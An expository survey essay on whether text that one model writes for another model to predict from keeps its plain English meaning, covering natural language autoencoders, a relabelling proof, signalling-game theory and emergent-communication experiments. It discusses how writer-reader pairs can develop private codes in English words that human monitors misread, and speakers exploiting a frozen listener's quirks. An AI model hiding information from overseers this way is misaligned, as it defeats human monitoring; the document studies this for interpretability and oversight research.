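# Testing whether a textual state means what it says by giving it to independent readers

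## What is being asked, and what counts as an independent reader

Some AI systems keep their working memory in ordinary language. A large language model (LLM) reads a long record, such as a student's past answers or the moves in a game so far, and writes a short text about it. A later step predicts what comes next from that text alone. A *textual state* is a text that a system writes to carry forward what it has gathered, and from which it or another model makes predictions. The *writer* is the model that produces the text, and a *reader* is any model or person that predicts from it.

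Part of the appeal of a textual state is that people can read it. A vector of several thousand numbers is no help to a teacher, but a line like "forgets to carry in addition" seems to give her exactly what the system has concluded about her pupil. It does so only if the reading model uses the words roughly as she does, and accurate predictions don't establish that. Engineers usually train the writing and reading models together, or train one to suit the other, and the pair can develop a private code that happens to use English words. An obvious check is to give the text to an independent reader, either a separately trained model or a person. If that reader's predictions improve too, that is evidence of something, but it is hard to say what.

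### Systems that predict from text alone

Berthon and van der Schaar (2025) give a clear example in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*. One LLM reads a student's answers to a set of questions and writes a summary of what the student knows. A second LLM receives only the summary and a new question, and estimates the probability that the student will answer correctly. For one dataset, they invented the students, giving each a list of mastered skills, unmastered skills and systematic misconceptions (one student fails any multiplication involving a 9). This lets them compare the summary with the student's true state. When they gave GPT-4o the true description instead of a summary, it predicted 98% of the answers correctly without training on the task.

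So plain English can express what this task needs, but writing the right English is harder. Berthon and van der Schaar used reinforcement learning to train a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as the writer, rewarding it for the accuracy of a frozen 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 20 unseen questions per student. Accuracy soon exceeded the level reached with GPT-4o, and the summaries matched the true states better, as graded by GPT-5. The rate at which they caught misconceptions did not change significantly, though, so a text can apparently become more useful without improving on every point a teacher would care about.

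Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) work with text adventure games in *Textual Belief States for World Models*. Their model reads the history of moves and scenes and writes a list of short facts, such as "at(P, kitchen)" for the player's location. Without access to the history, it then updates the list for the next action and predicts the scene the player will see. A single LLM does all three steps with the same weights, and the main reward is the accuracy of the predicted scene. In one example from the paper, the player has just walked out of a bathroom into a corridor, and the list contains the entry "fried(cookbook)". The system's vocabulary defines "fried" as food cooked on a stove. The model still correctly predicted that the player would see a corridor, but it got some of the exits wrong.

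The fried cookbook entry could be noise that the reading step ignores, or a mark that it uses for some purpose unrelated to frying. Deleting the entry and predicting again would show whether the reading step uses it, but not what the entry is used as. Gao and colleagues make a deletion test of this kind a small part of their reward.

Several such systems exist. *TimeSRL* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turns two weeks of phone and wearable data into a summary and predicts an anxiety or depression score from it. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) chooses each action from a "belief state" that it rewrites after every observation. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) lists ABBEL, StateAct and PABU as agents that keep their state as a structured natural-language summary, and adds a marker of uncertainty to each claim in its own. In TimeSRL, as in the adventure-game system, the same weights write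 and read the text. Fan and colleagues chose this so that the reward for a good prediction also shapes the summary. They penalise drift from the original pretrained model to keep the language fluent, which discourages a private code but doesn't rule one out.

### A room with a door and a lamp

A room has one door, open or closed, and one lamp, on or off. A writer sees the room and sends one of four English sentences, one for each combination, such as "The door is open and the lamp is on." A reader that cannot see the room gets the sentence and predicts what a camera in the room will show. Even if the reader is right every time, that answers only one of at least three questions worth asking.

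*Is the text useful to its reader?* Yes. Take the sentence away and the predictions get worse.

*Does the plain reading carry the information?* The plain reading is what a competent speaker of the language would take the text to say. Suppose the writer has swapped two sentences: it sends "The door is open and the lamp is off" exactly when the door is closed and the lamp is on, and vice versa. If the reader has learned the swap, its predictions stay perfect, but anyone who trusts the plain reading will be wrong about both the door and the lamp. Such wording is a *private code*, meaning that the reader who trained with the writer relies on it in a sense other than its plain reading.

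*Is that reading true?* Suppose the exchange never happened, but the writer adds a flourish: "The door is open and the lamp is on, because the caretaker is reading." An English speaker gets the door and the lamp right from this, and there is no caretaker. Since the score depends only on the door and the lamp, the caretaker costs nothing. Falsehoods that the task does depend on are another matter. Lidayan and colleagues traced many of their agents' failures to errors in the belief state, such as the false assumption that a secret code could not repeat a character. Prediction tests catch errors of that sort and let the caretaker through. (Truth without usefulness is easy to come by as well: "The room has a door" is true every night and predicts nothing.)

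### Four routes from a text to a good prediction

When a reader does better with a text in hand, or simply does well, the success can come from several places.

1. The plain meaning. The sentence describes an open door, the reader takes it that way, and the camera shows an open door.
2. A private code, like the exchanged sentences above.
3. A statistical regularity that several models share. Imagine a writer that mentions only the door, but writes "The door is open" when the lamp is on and "The door stands open" when it is off. Other models might lean the same way because they learned from much the same books, in which doors stand open mostly in dark, deserted houses. No competent speaker would take either sentence to be about the lamp, yet a second model could predict the lamp from it.
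4. The reader's own background knowledge. If the lamp is on most nights, a reader can predict "on" without any help.

In practice, one text can use all four of these at once. Background knowledge is the easiest to subtract. Suppose the door is closed on nine nights in ten and the lamp is on, independently, on nine nights in ten. Always guessing "closed, on" is then right 81% of the time, so a reader that scores 85% has learned very little from the text. Experimenters often handle this with a *shuffled-text baseline*, the score a reader gets when given a text written for a different case. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) scores readers against a floor of this kind, because a reader can sometimes pick the right answer from the set of candidates without any evidence.

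In this room, a reader that trusts a sentence from the wrong night scores only about 67%, well below the 81% it would get by ignoring the sentence. Beating the shuffled score therefore proves only that the reader responds to the text. *Transfer* means that an independent reader's predictions improve when it gets the text, so testing for transfer requires comparing its predictions with and without the text.

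### Retrained readers and outside readers

The *original reader* is the model that trained together with the writer to predict from its texts. An *independent reader* is any human or model that did not train with the writer. The large Gemma model in the student summaries is a borderline case. Its weights never changed, so it could not learn a code, but its score was the writer's reward, so the writer was fitted to it. It would be odd to count it as independent for that reason.

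Whether an independent reader has trained on the writer's texts matters more than whether it is a machine or a person. A *retrained reader* first learns from examples of this writer's texts, paired with what actually happened. An *outside reader* has never trained on this writer's texts and relies on what it already knows of the language. A person can be either kind. For example, someone who studies fifty of the writer's sentences alongside fifty camera images before the test begins is a retrained reader.

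If a retrained reader and an outside reader both receive the exchanged sentences, the retrained reader will learn the exchange within a few nights and then score 100%. Its success shows that the writer's code is regular enough for a newcomer to learn and doesn't depend on the original reader's weights. It doesn't show whether the words have their ordinary senses. The outside reader takes the sentences at face value and gets the two exchanged cases wrong, which exposes the code. Success by an outside reader is therefore evidence of plain meaning in a way that success by a retrained reader is not.

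An outside reader's accuracy is imperfect evidence of whether the text means what it says. If all four states of the room are equally common, the outside reader in this example is right half the time, against 25% for blind guessing. Reporting only that an untrained reader "did twice as well as chance" would be true, but it would leave out that half of the writer's sentences are in code.

| What supports the prediction | Original reader | Retrained reader | Outside reader |
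|---|---|---|---|
| Plain meaning | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Private code | succeeds | succeeds after enough examples | fails |
| Regularity shared among models | succeeds | succeeds | a similar model may succeed; a person probably fails |
| Background knowledge | succeeds, even without the text | succeeds, even without the text | succeeds, even without the text |

Retraining a reader on examples teaches it more than a vocabulary. Berthon and van der Schaar had GPT-5 write student summaries, and they fine-tuned a small Gemma model on such summaries paired with students' real results. The Gemma model predicted better than GPT-5 did when reading its own summaries with no extra training. The small model may have learned how GPT-5 phrases things, or it may equally have learned how often students get questions right, which is background knowledge that doesn't depend on the text. A retrained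 reader's score mixes the two unless someone also trains a reader on shuffled texts, or on no text.

### Referential games and natural language autoencoders

Much of the evidence on new readers comes from *referential games*, which descend from a thought experiment by the philosopher David Lewis about how signals get their meaning. A speaker sees a target, say one photograph of the room, and sends a message. A listener sees the message and several photographs, and both players get a reward if it picks the right one. In research on emergent communication, the players are neural networks and the message is often a string of symbols that mean nothing until the pair settles on a convention. Denamganaï calls the version in which the listener picks from candidates discriminative, and also describes a generative version in which the listener must rebuild the target from the message. A discriminative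 message only has to distinguish the target from the other candidates, so if the photographs differ only in the door, a pair can win without signalling anything about the lamp. When the symbols start out meaningless, a new listener has no plain reading to fall back on, so these games isolate the question of whether it can *learn* a code.

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) is much closer to a real textual state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, wanted to read a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that make up its internal state at a given point in a text. Their writer, the activation verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$ in words. Their original reader, the activation reconstructor, turns $z$ back into a list of numbers. Training minimises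 the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

At each step the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression from the descriptions it has just received, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward the smaller the error. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

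$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned that average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tune both halves on summaries of text that another model wrote, which typically brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Joint training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

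Nothing in the loss requires $z$ to be readable or related in meaning to $h$. In early experiments without the warm start on summaries, some runs began producing garbled text while the FVE went *up*. The warm start and a penalty on drift keep the descriptions looking like English, but the words may not keep their English meanings. Denamganaï proves that this can't be determined from any reconstruction score, because a consistent relabelling of the texts that the reconstructor undoes leaves every such score unchanged.

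An NLA describes an activation and not the outside world, which limits the comparison with a summary of a student or a room. If the model under study has mistaken a closed door for an open one, a faithful description of its activation will mention an open door. Researchers also can't look up what an activation encodes, the way they can look up a simulated student's misconceptions. They can still check the description's claims about the passage the model was reading, and a substantial share of those claims are false.

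An NLA is still a close test case, because the arrangement is otherwise the same. Text is the only channel, the main objective rewards the original reader's success, and people then read the result as English, as Anthropic did when it used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Denamganaï describes the verbalizer as a speaker that trains with one listener and then has to serve another, the human monitor. An NLA probably leaves more room for a private code than a student summary does. A student's next answer is either right or wrong, which is a single bit, whereas an NLA has to convey an activation's thousands of coordinates in fewer than 500 tokens, and any quirk of wording that slightly improves the reconstruction earns some reward.

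## Why the original reader's accuracy leaves meaning open

A few lines are enough to prove Denamganaï's claim that no reconstruction score can detect a consistent relabelling. The proof applies to any system whose training rewards only the original reader's predictions, not just to systems that use activations.

### The relabelling argument

Let $W$ be the writer, which turns a situation $x$ into a text, and let $R$ be the original reader, which turns the text into a prediction. (In an NLA, $x$ is an activation and the prediction is the rebuilt activation.) Training compares $R(W(x))$ with the truth, so the score depends on $W$ and $R$ only through their composition $R \circ W$, which maps each situation to a prediction.

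Now take any rule $\sigma$ that permutes the possible texts, so that each text goes to exactly one text and no two go to the same one. Make the writer apply $\sigma$ to whatever it was about to send, and make the reader undo $\sigma$ before it reads. Then

$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ W) = R \circ (\sigma^{-1} \circ \sigma) \circ W = R \circ W.$$

The two extra steps cancel, so each situation leads to the same prediction as before. Any score that depends only on predictions therefore stays the same. This is Denamganaï's Proposition 3.8.

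Proposition 3.9 is about a reader $M$ that knows nothing of $\sigma$. When the writer would once have sent $z$, $M$ now receives $\sigma(z)$ and reads it in its usual way. Compare this with leaving the writer alone and giving $M$ the odd habit of applying $\sigma$ to every text before reading it. That altered reader, $M \circ \sigma$, receives $z$ and also ends up reading $\sigma(z)$. The two make the same judgements in every case, so they get the same score:

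$$J_M(\sigma \circ W) = J_{M \circ \sigma}(W),$$

where $J_M(W)$ is $M$'s score on the texts of $W$. In other words, recoding the writer has exactly the same effect as misreading it. $M$'s score can survive every relabelling only if $M$ would do equally well however it interpreted the words, as a reader that ignores the text would. For any reader that does depend on meaning, there are pairs with identical training scores whose texts it reads well and badly, and no threshold on the training score will separate them.

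The proof doesn't cover scores that depend on the text itself. A penalty on drift from a pretrained model depends on the wording, so a relabelling can change it. But the deletion test that Gao and colleagues reward can't detect a code that replaces the entries of a list one at a time. Deleting an entry before or after relabelling gives the same list, so the pair passes as before. Denamganaï cautions that the propositions compare only relabellings of a single pair, and that among the pairs training actually produces, better reconstruction might still tend to go with more readable text.

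### Twenty-four codes for one room

In the room with a door and a lamp, there are four states and four sentences, so a writer that uses each sentence for exactly one state has $4! = 24$ ways to assign them. An original reader that has learned the assignment scores 100% whichever of the 24 the writer uses. A reader that takes the sentences at face value is right only in states where the assigned sentence is true. If the four states are equally common, the scores are as follows.

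| Sentences used in their plain sense | Number of assignments | Original reader | Reader of plain English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 8 | 100% | 25% |
| 0 | 9 | 100% | 0% |

There is no row for three because if three sentences are matched to their own states, the fourth must be too. The average over all 24 assignments is 25%, the same as blind guessing, because each sentence lands on its own state in six of them. Denamganaï observes more generally that under a relabelling chosen completely at random, the reader receives a random text regardless of what the writer started from, so a face-value reader does no better than it would with a text about something else.

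### Why the reward does not favour English

Philosophers had this problem before engineers did. Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), starts from the platitude that "Words might be used to mean almost anything" and tries to explain what makes them mean what they do. He begins with coordination problems, in which people want their actions to fit together and could achieve this in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) retells his example of the sexton and Paul Revere. The sexton sees whether the redcoats are staying at home, coming by land or coming by sea, and hangs zero, one or two lanterns in the belfry. Revere acts on the number. Two lanterns could just as well have meant "by land" if both men had understood them that way.

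Roughly, Lewis calls a regularity in a group's behaviour a convention if everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform given that the others do. There must also be another regularity that would have worked if people had followed it instead, and this last condition makes conventions arbitrary. Two people are enough. Lewis describes a pair who meet at the same place every week until neither needs to mention it, and he counts that as a convention. A writer and its original reader are also a population of two. They use the words of a much larger population, the speakers of English, but their reward depends only on agreeing with each other.

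Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, analyses a close relative of the referential game. The receiver answers the sender's signal with an act, and both get a payoff of 1 if the act suits the state and 0 otherwise. Any perfect arrangement remains perfect if both players permute the signals in the same way, as with the room's 24 assignments. Each perfect arrangement is also *strict*, meaning that if either player alone changes strategy, both do worse. If a pair has settled on the two exchanged sentences from earlier and only the writer goes back to plain English, accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. More training on the same reward will therefore tend to preserve a code once the pair has it.

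High enough accuracy does rule out *pooling*, which Skyrms also describes. In pooling, the sender sends the same signal in every state and the receiver always chooses the act that suits the most likely state. In the version of the room where the door is usually closed and the lamp usually on, a pooling pair scores 81% with a text that carries no information about the room. A pair that reliably scores higher must be passing information in the text, though the score doesn't show how the text encodes it.

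Neural networks may count as having conventions under accounts less demanding than Lewis's, whose definition requires expectations and, in its full form, common knowledge of them. Ruth Millikan, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her view, treats a convention as a pattern that people reproduce mainly because of precedent, and doesn't consider rationality essential to it. In Skyrms's models, populations settle into signalling systems by differential reproduction alone, under equations that also describe a limiting case of reinforcement learning. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that even a single individual can develop arbitrary conventions that coordinate past and future selves. The text-adventure model is in a similar position, since the same weights write a list of facts and later read it.

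### How much perfect transfer shows

Suppose an outside reader who knows only English predicts the camera correctly in all four states. This result is certain if the writer uses plain English, but has a 1 in 24 chance if the writer picked at random from the 24 possible ways to match sentences to states. The result therefore favours plain meaning over a randomly chosen code by 24 to 1, and someone who began at even odds should then be 96% confident of plain meaning. With ten states and ten sentences, the ratio would be 3,628,800 to 1.

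These figures are less impressive than they look. The one success in 24 is the plain assignment itself, which a random pick would have hit by luck. Perfect transfer therefore counts only against the idea that training is no more likely to produce the plain English assignment than any other, which hardly anyone believes about a language model. In Skyrms's models, the signalling system that emerges depends on how the players happen to behave at the start, and a writer built from a pretrained model starts out writing English. For NLAs, the warm start on summaries of text makes English more likely still.

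A random code would also be too hard for the original reader. A random permutation of all the texts a model could write in 500 tokens has no description much shorter than the full list, and no network could store it. Any code that a pair can learn must therefore be systematic. Critics of Lewis's theory of language similarly argued that speakers understand a potential infinity of sentences and can hardly have mastered a separate convention for each, so it is more natural to look for the conventions in words and the ways they combine. In the room, a word-by-word code can swap "open" with "closed", "on" with "off", and the clause about the door with the clause about the lamp. Any combination of these swaps is possible, which gives $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ codes, including plain English. Perfect transfer therefore favours plain English over a random pick from the eight by only 8 to 1.

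The more likely danger is a writer that uses English for nearly everything and a code for a few claims. In the room where the door is usually closed and the lamp usually on, the writer might swap only the two sentences that begin "The door is open". An English reader would then be wrong about the lamp whenever the door is open. That happens on only one night in ten, so the reader would still score 90%, against the 81% it could get with no text. Judging by the total, the text would seem useful and the reader would seem to make occasional mistakes. An analyst who scored the lamp separately on open-door nights would find the reader wrong every time.

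The size of the test also matters. A face-value reader of this writer has a 4% chance of making no mistakes on thirty randomly chosen nights (0.9 to the thirtieth power). A perfect record on those nights therefore favours plain English over this particular code by about 24 to 1, which matches the earlier figure by coincidence. If the code affects one night in a thousand, the same record favours plain English by only 1.03 to 1, and it would take about 3,200 perfect nights to get back to 24 to 1. Detection is harder in real tasks because a student may get a question wrong through carelessness. Even an ideal reader of an ideal summary then makes errors, which make it very hard to detect a code that lowers accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point.

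These ratios are not evidence against a code that both readers share, as they might if both came from the same base model. A shared code would make perfect transfer just as certain as plain English would, so the ratio is 1 to 1 however many nights the test lasts.

### What a failure to transfer leaves open

A text may contain information even if the second reader gets nothing from it, but ordinary information theory makes it hard to explain why. Shannon's mutual information measures how much a text reveals to a reader with unlimited computing power. In the room with equally common states, the mutual information is 2 bits under all 24 assignments, including the nine where an English speaker is always wrong.

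Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that depends on the reader. They begin with a *predictive family* $\mathcal{V}$, the set of prediction rules that the reader is able to use. A rule $f$ takes a text $X$, or no text ($\varnothing$), and gives a probability for each possible outcome $Y$. The $\mathcal{V}$-entropy is the average surprise under the best rule in the family,

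$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right],$$

and the *usable information*, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the amount by which the text reduces it:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

This is the test for transfer in mathematical form. When $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, it reduces to Shannon's measure.

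Suppose a family of readers know English and can trust a sentence completely, partly or not at all, but cannot reinterpret it. The plain assignment gives them 2 bits. The six assignments that keep two sentences in their plain sense give about 0.21 bits each. The best policy for these six is to put a probability of one half on the state the sentence describes and one sixth on each of the others. The remaining 17 assignments give nothing, because these readers can do no better than ignore the text. If the family also includes rules for decoding every assignment, as it does for a reader who can learn from examples, all 24 assignments give 2 bits.

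Xu and colleagues use encryption as an example. A reader with unlimited computation could get the same information from an RSA-encrypted message as from its plaintext, but a language-processing model will get almost nothing from the encrypted version. Decrypting the message adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it adds a great deal in Xu and colleagues' sense. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes this as making existing information more usable without creating any. Good summaries do the same. An NLA's description can't contain more information about the passage than the activation it came from, as Denamganaï proves, but it could make a fact easier for a particular reader to use.

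So when an outside reader fails, its family may lack the rule it needs. If the original reader's predictions improve with the text, the text certainly contains the information, but the writer may still not be using a code. "White is in zugzwang" is plain English to a chess player. A small model that fails to predict the next move from it may not know the word, or may know it but be unable to work out what follows. Retraining the small model on examples won't show why it failed, because the examples could teach it a code, chess vocabulary or something about chess itself.

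Xu and colleagues require every family of predictors to include the option of ignoring the text, so usable information is never negative. In an experiment, however, the outside reader is one fixed rule, and it may rely on a text that it would do better to ignore, like the reader given a sentence from the wrong night. Measured transfer can therefore be negative even when the same model, after retraining, could use the text to predict better. Enlarging the family never makes the best prediction worse, but it weakens the evidence about plain meaning, for the same reason that retraining a reader does.

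### Training signals to carry only grounded meaning

Another approach is to stop the code from forming. Researchers on *zero-shot coordination*, the problem of cooperating with a partner one has never trained with, have tried to do this with training methods. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) prove an earlier result related to Proposition 3.8, that relabelling both partners in the same way, under any symmetry of a cooperative game, leaves their joint return unchanged. Separately trained pairs can break the symmetry in different ways, and agents from different pairs can then fail to cooperate.

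Other-play trains each agent with a partner whose labels have been shuffled at random. In one game, two strangers must choose the same lever out of ten, where nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train only with themselves settle on one of the nine and fail to match each other at test time. Agents trained with other-play choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can both identify. If any of the four sentences about the room may stand for any state, shuffling them in the same way leaves the reader with a 25% chance of guessing correctly.

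*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses the meaning of signals more directly, by separating what a signal establishes by itself from what it conveys by agreement. It uses the card game Hanabi, in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and give each other hints. Hints must be true, so if a partner indicates that a card is green, it is green. This is *grounded* information. If the partners have agreed to name a colour only when the card is safe to play, "green" also means "playable", but only to them.

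Off-belief learning trains a policy $\pi_1$ under a deliberately false assumption. At each step, the agent assumes that everyone has followed a fixed policy $\pi_0$ so far and will follow $\pi_1$ from now on. If $\pi_0$ chooses actions completely at random, a player's choice of hint reveals nothing about what that player knows, so the agent can learn only the fact that the rules guarantee. The agent still expects sensible play in future, so it has a reason to reveal facts that its partner can use. Hu and colleagues prove that each $\pi_0$ leads to a single $\pi_1$, given a fixed amount of randomness in the choice of actions. They also prove that if $\pi_0$ ignores private information, $\pi_1$ approaches the best policy possible on grounded information alone as that randomness shrinks to zero.

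In one small game, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob can guess which it is, for 10 points if he is right and minus 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess, for half a point. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Pairs trained in the ordinary way use the light and get 10 points. When Hu and colleagues matched agents from different training runs, about half the pairs got 10 points and the rest got minus 10, because the light being on meant "dog" in some runs and "cat" in others. Agents trained by off-belief learning removed the barrier and got 5 points with any partner trained by the same method.

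In two-player Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, agents without conventions averaged 20.92 with themselves and 20.85 with partners from other runs. Hu and colleagues then repeated the procedure, using each level's policy as $\pi_0$ for the next, which brings conventions back in an order that every run should share. By the fourth level, the averages were 24.10 and 23.76, respectively. When paired with a bot that imitates human players, fourth-level agents averaged 16.76, while agents trained with other-play averaged 8.55.

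A textual state is more like the free light than like a Hanabi hint, because nothing forces the sentence "The door is open" to be true. A random writer would send it as often when the door is closed as when it is open, so a reader trained by off-belief learning from a random $\pi_0$ would ignore the text. For text, the starting policy would have to be something like a truthful speaker of English. The reader would then take each sentence at face value, and the writer would gain only from sentences that help such a reader. Berthon and van der Schaar's frozen reader is fairly close to this arrangement, but it interprets text as one particular pretrained model does, quirks included. Starting the pair off with meaningful signals would not be enough. Hu and colleagues note that ordinary agents given the grounded beliefs as an extra input still develop conventions, and the input loses its meaning.

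*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) finds that removing arbitrary conventions does not determine what agents should coordinate around when several possible referents remain symmetric. Its remedy is to give the agents a shared signal from the situation, namely what both are attending to. A text meant for people already has a common reference point in English, but by Lewis's account English is as arbitrary as any code the pair might invent. A training method therefore has to hold the writer to English specifically, and a reward for the original reader's accuracy cannot distinguish English from other conventions.

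## Experiments with new listeners in learned communication games

Researchers first replaced the reader in referential games, where the speaker is the writer and the listener is the reader. A listener taken from another pair usually understands very little. In an early example, *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (Bullard, Meier and colleagues, 2020) trained simulated bodies to signal one of ten intents by moving their limbs. Pairs that trained together were almost always right, but an observer from another pair could not read the movements straight away under any of the training methods.

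Bullard and colleagues then trained a new observer on one set of actors and tested it on actors it had never watched. It scored about 34%, the same as always guessing the most common intent. The score rose to about 61% when they pretrained the actors to use little energy and showed the observer only how much energy each movement took. Actors and observers that had not trained together could then coordinate by matching common intents with low-energy movements, but ordinary words have no built-in energy differences of this kind.

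*Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) finds the same gap. Agents that learned to send steering information succeeded 98% of the time with their own partners and 14% with independently trained ones. The best relabelling the experimenters could construct left at least 77% of the gap, so the codes differed by more than the permutations in Denamganaï's proof. One likely reason is that a message mixed the region where the goal lay with the direction to steer. Different pairs may have mixed these differently, and swapping symbols one for one can't undo that.

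### Codes that newcomers learn quickly

Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, asked how fast a new listener could learn an existing code. Their game has 32 objects, one for each combination of eight colours and four shapes. The speaker sends two symbols from an alphabet of eight, and the listener picks the object from five candidates. They first compared hand-made languages. One used a symbol for the colour and a symbol for the shape, and the others shuffled the same messages among the objects. New listeners learned the first language much faster.

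Li and Bowling then tried to get speakers to develop orderly languages by themselves. One group of speakers trained with a single listener for 300,000 iterations. Another group trained equally long but got a new, untrained listener every 6,000 iterations, 50 listeners in all. Both groups ended at about 97% accuracy. They then froze the speakers and gave each one 30 new listeners, which learned faster from the speakers that had trained with a series of listeners. The languages of speakers that kept a single listener became harder to teach as training went on.

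The resets also affected the structure of the languages, which Li and Bowling measured by *topographic similarity*, the correlation between how much two objects differ and how much their messages differ. Averaged over 1,000 runs, it rose to 0.59 with resets and fell to 0.51 without them. Most languages were much less structured than the best ones, one of which scored 0.97 and used "cd" for a red star, "cg" for a red square and "hd" for a blue star.

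Replacing listeners gradually worked less well. When one of ten listeners was replaced every 600 iterations, similarity stayed around 0.56, but replacing all ten at once brought it back to 0.59. Li and Bowling argue that a speaker changes its code only when its reward drops sharply, and the reward barely changes if nine of the ten listeners still understand the old code.

These results all concern retrained readers. Each time a new listener arrived, accuracy fell to 20%, which is chance with five candidates, no matter how orderly the code had become. A more orderly code helped the new listener only once it began training.

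### New listeners on new tasks

A new listener trained on the same game may learn only what that game requires. In *Emergent Communication at Scale*, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) therefore froze the speaker, collected its messages about photographs, and trained new listeners to use them for other tasks, such as naming the person shown or redrawing the picture. They called this test *ease and transfer learning*.

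New listeners did much better when the speakers had trained on a harder game. When speakers had trained with 16 candidate photographs of celebrities, new listeners used their messages to name the right person 16% of the time. With 1,024 candidates, this rose to 44%. Performance on the new tasks correlated strongly with how well the original pairs handled unseen photographs (above 0.9), but not significantly with topographic similarity. Researchers still disagree about how structure relates to generalisation (*Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*, 2026), so a structured code may not work on new material.

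Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, repeated the test. Their new listeners picked a celebrity's photograph out of 4,096, with noise added to the images, 62% of the time, but named the person, out of some 10,000 possible names, only about 1% of the time. Vital and colleagues conclude that the messages leave out identity because the original game doesn't require it. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the earlier 44%, since their rerun of Chaabouni and colleagues' own design also scored 1%. They say the 2022 paper gives too little detail to reproduce the test, so the difference may come from how each team trained the new listeners. If so, the 1% reflects that training and can't show what the messages contain.

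A high score can mislead as well. The new listeners judged attributes such as hair colour correctly about 85% of the time. When Vital and colleagues hid about half the symbols in each message, the attribute score stayed at 85%, while accuracy at picking the photograph fell from 62% to 26%. A listener that ignored the messages and always gave the more common answer would also score the same with symbols hidden. Measuring how much of the 85% came from the messages would require a shuffled-text baseline.

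### Listeners that know the words but not the speaker

In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) first trained each listener on correct captions, such as "blue circle", for simple pictures, then froze it. They then trained a speaker to make one of these listeners choose the right picture out of three. They tested the speaker with other listeners, which had learned from different captions of the same kind and played no part in the speaker's training.

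When the speaker could use only the 15 tokens found in the captions, it scored 90% on new games with its training listener and 80% with held-out listeners. Wang and colleagues then let it use the full vocabulary of GPT-2, an early large language model, which has roughly 51,000 tokens. It scored 94% with its training listener but 36% with the held-out listeners, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Only 1% of the tokens it produced appear in the captions.

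The training listener never changed, so it can't have learned a code. The speaker had found strings that this particular network happened to respond to. Wang and colleagues traced the problem to overconfidence. Given nonsense, a single listener chose a picture with near certainty, when it should have spread the probability across several pictures. Another network is equally confident about the same nonsense but picks a different picture.

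The same could happen with Berthon and van der Schaar's student summaries, where the reader is also frozen. The risk is probably smaller, because the reader is a large pretrained model that has seen nearly all of its vocabulary in use, whereas Wang and colleagues' listeners had seen only a few words. But even a large model responds oddly to some text, and reinforcement learning is good at finding such text.

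To fix this, Wang and colleagues trained the speaker against up to 30 frozen listeners at once, averaging their probabilities. A nonsense string that sways one listener will usually not sway the rest, so the speaker gains more from words they have all learned. As the number of listeners grew, the gap between training and held-out listeners closed, and the share of tokens that occur in captions rose from 1% to 48%. Randomly switching off parts of one listener to imitate several did not help.

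The held-out listeners did well even though about half of the tokens still had nothing to do with shapes or colours. Those tokens may have been padding that every listener ignored, or they may have carried information through a regularity that the listeners shared because they had the same design and learned from the same kind of captions. The listeners' accuracy would be the same in both cases, so a person who wants to understand the messages can't use it to find out which is true.

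### Fluent English with the wrong meaning

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) keeps the original listener, but its game has a correct English version of every message. One network translates a French caption into English, and a second translates that English into German. Both first learn from real translations. They then train together, with a reward for the first network when the second assigns high probability to the correct German. The reward does not include any check of the English itself.

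Lee and colleagues scored both steps with BLEU, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

| Training | French to English | French to German via English |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second network trained further | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Joint training | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Joint, with image grounding | 14.2 | 26.2 |
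| Joint, with fluency reward | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Joint, with both | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Joint training improved the German but made the English much worse. In one run, the first network began to write "punk" for "child", doing so in 15 of the 35 test captions that mention a child. The second network still correctly translated "punk" as "Kind", the German for "child". Nothing in the training data connects the two words, so the networks, which started out with real English, must have developed this private code during joint training.

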